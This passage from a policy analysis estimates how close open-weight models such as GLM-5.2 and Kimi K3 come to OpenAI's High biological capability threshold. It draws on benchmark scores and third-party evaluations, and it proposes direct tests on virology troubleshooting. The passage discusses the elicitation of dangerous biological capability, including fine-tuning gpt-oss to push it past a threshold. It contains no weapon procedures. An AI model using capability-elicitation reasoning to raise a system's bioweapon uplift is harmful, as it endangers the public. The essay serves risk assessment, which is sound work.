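CAISI calculated the rating with a simple form of item response theory that gives each model a single ability score for all subjects. That is a reasonable way to summarise many results, but it cannot reveal that a model is good at programming and poor at biology. Even if one of the 15 benchmarks did test laboratory troubleshooting, a 30-point weakness on it would lower a simple average of the scores by only

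30/15 = 2 points.

GLM-5.2's uneven abilities give some reason for caution. Its cybersecurity skills were closer to the frontier than its overall ability, which suggests that it was further behind in something else. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, it scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5%, while the three closed models that CAISI tested scored from 79% to 83%. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and the lowest-scoring closed model could easily be due to chance.

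Biology in particular might also lag for several reasons. Developers competing on programming have little commercial motive to pay biologists for training questions. Some developers filter hazardous biology out of their data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Much laboratory knowledge is also tacit, so a company cannot get it just by training on more public text. These are possible explanations, and they apply to closed models to some extent too.

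The few direct results in biology suggest that the additional delay is small. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.2. Guerra's team at RAND found open models close to the frontier, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 5 at designing mutations without tools. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was already roughly level with o3 in August 2025, and OpenAI considered o3 close to its High capability threshold, so open models did not need to improve much after that to reach the level of ChatGPT Agent.

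The best open models of late 2026 therefore probably match ChatGPT Agent on written biology tests, and may well exceed it. The evidence that they match it on practical troubleshooting, where gpt-oss fell short, is weaker because none of these results measures that skill separately.

### What reaching that level would mean

Matching a model that OpenAI treats as High does not show that a model helps novices make a weapon. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Failing to rule out a risk takes much less evidence than demonstrating it, and the laboratory trial with novices that summer found no significant benefit from models of the same period.

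Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) quoted Guerra as saying that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This is consistent with her finding that open models are close to the frontier if closed models have not crossed those thresholds either. Her statement also does not establish whether open models have reached High, which is OpenAI's own threshold and one it applies as a precaution.

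Comparing the models directly on biology would be better than inferring their ability from other subjects. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on virology troubleshooting, ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, all of which it had also used to test gpt-oss. Running the same tests on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, with a browser and the same blocklists, would show how they compare with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.2. OpenAI could do this most easily because it has the unpublished questions and the earlier scores. SecureBio could do much the same with its virology questions.

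Such a test might not need any fine-tuning for capability. If an open model, as released, already outperformed ChatGPT Agent, its ceiling would be at least as high as its own score, and more training could only add to the concern. If it scored slightly lower, the developer could not conclude that it was below the July 2025 level without trying to train it past that level, as OpenAI did when it tried to train gpt-oss past o3.
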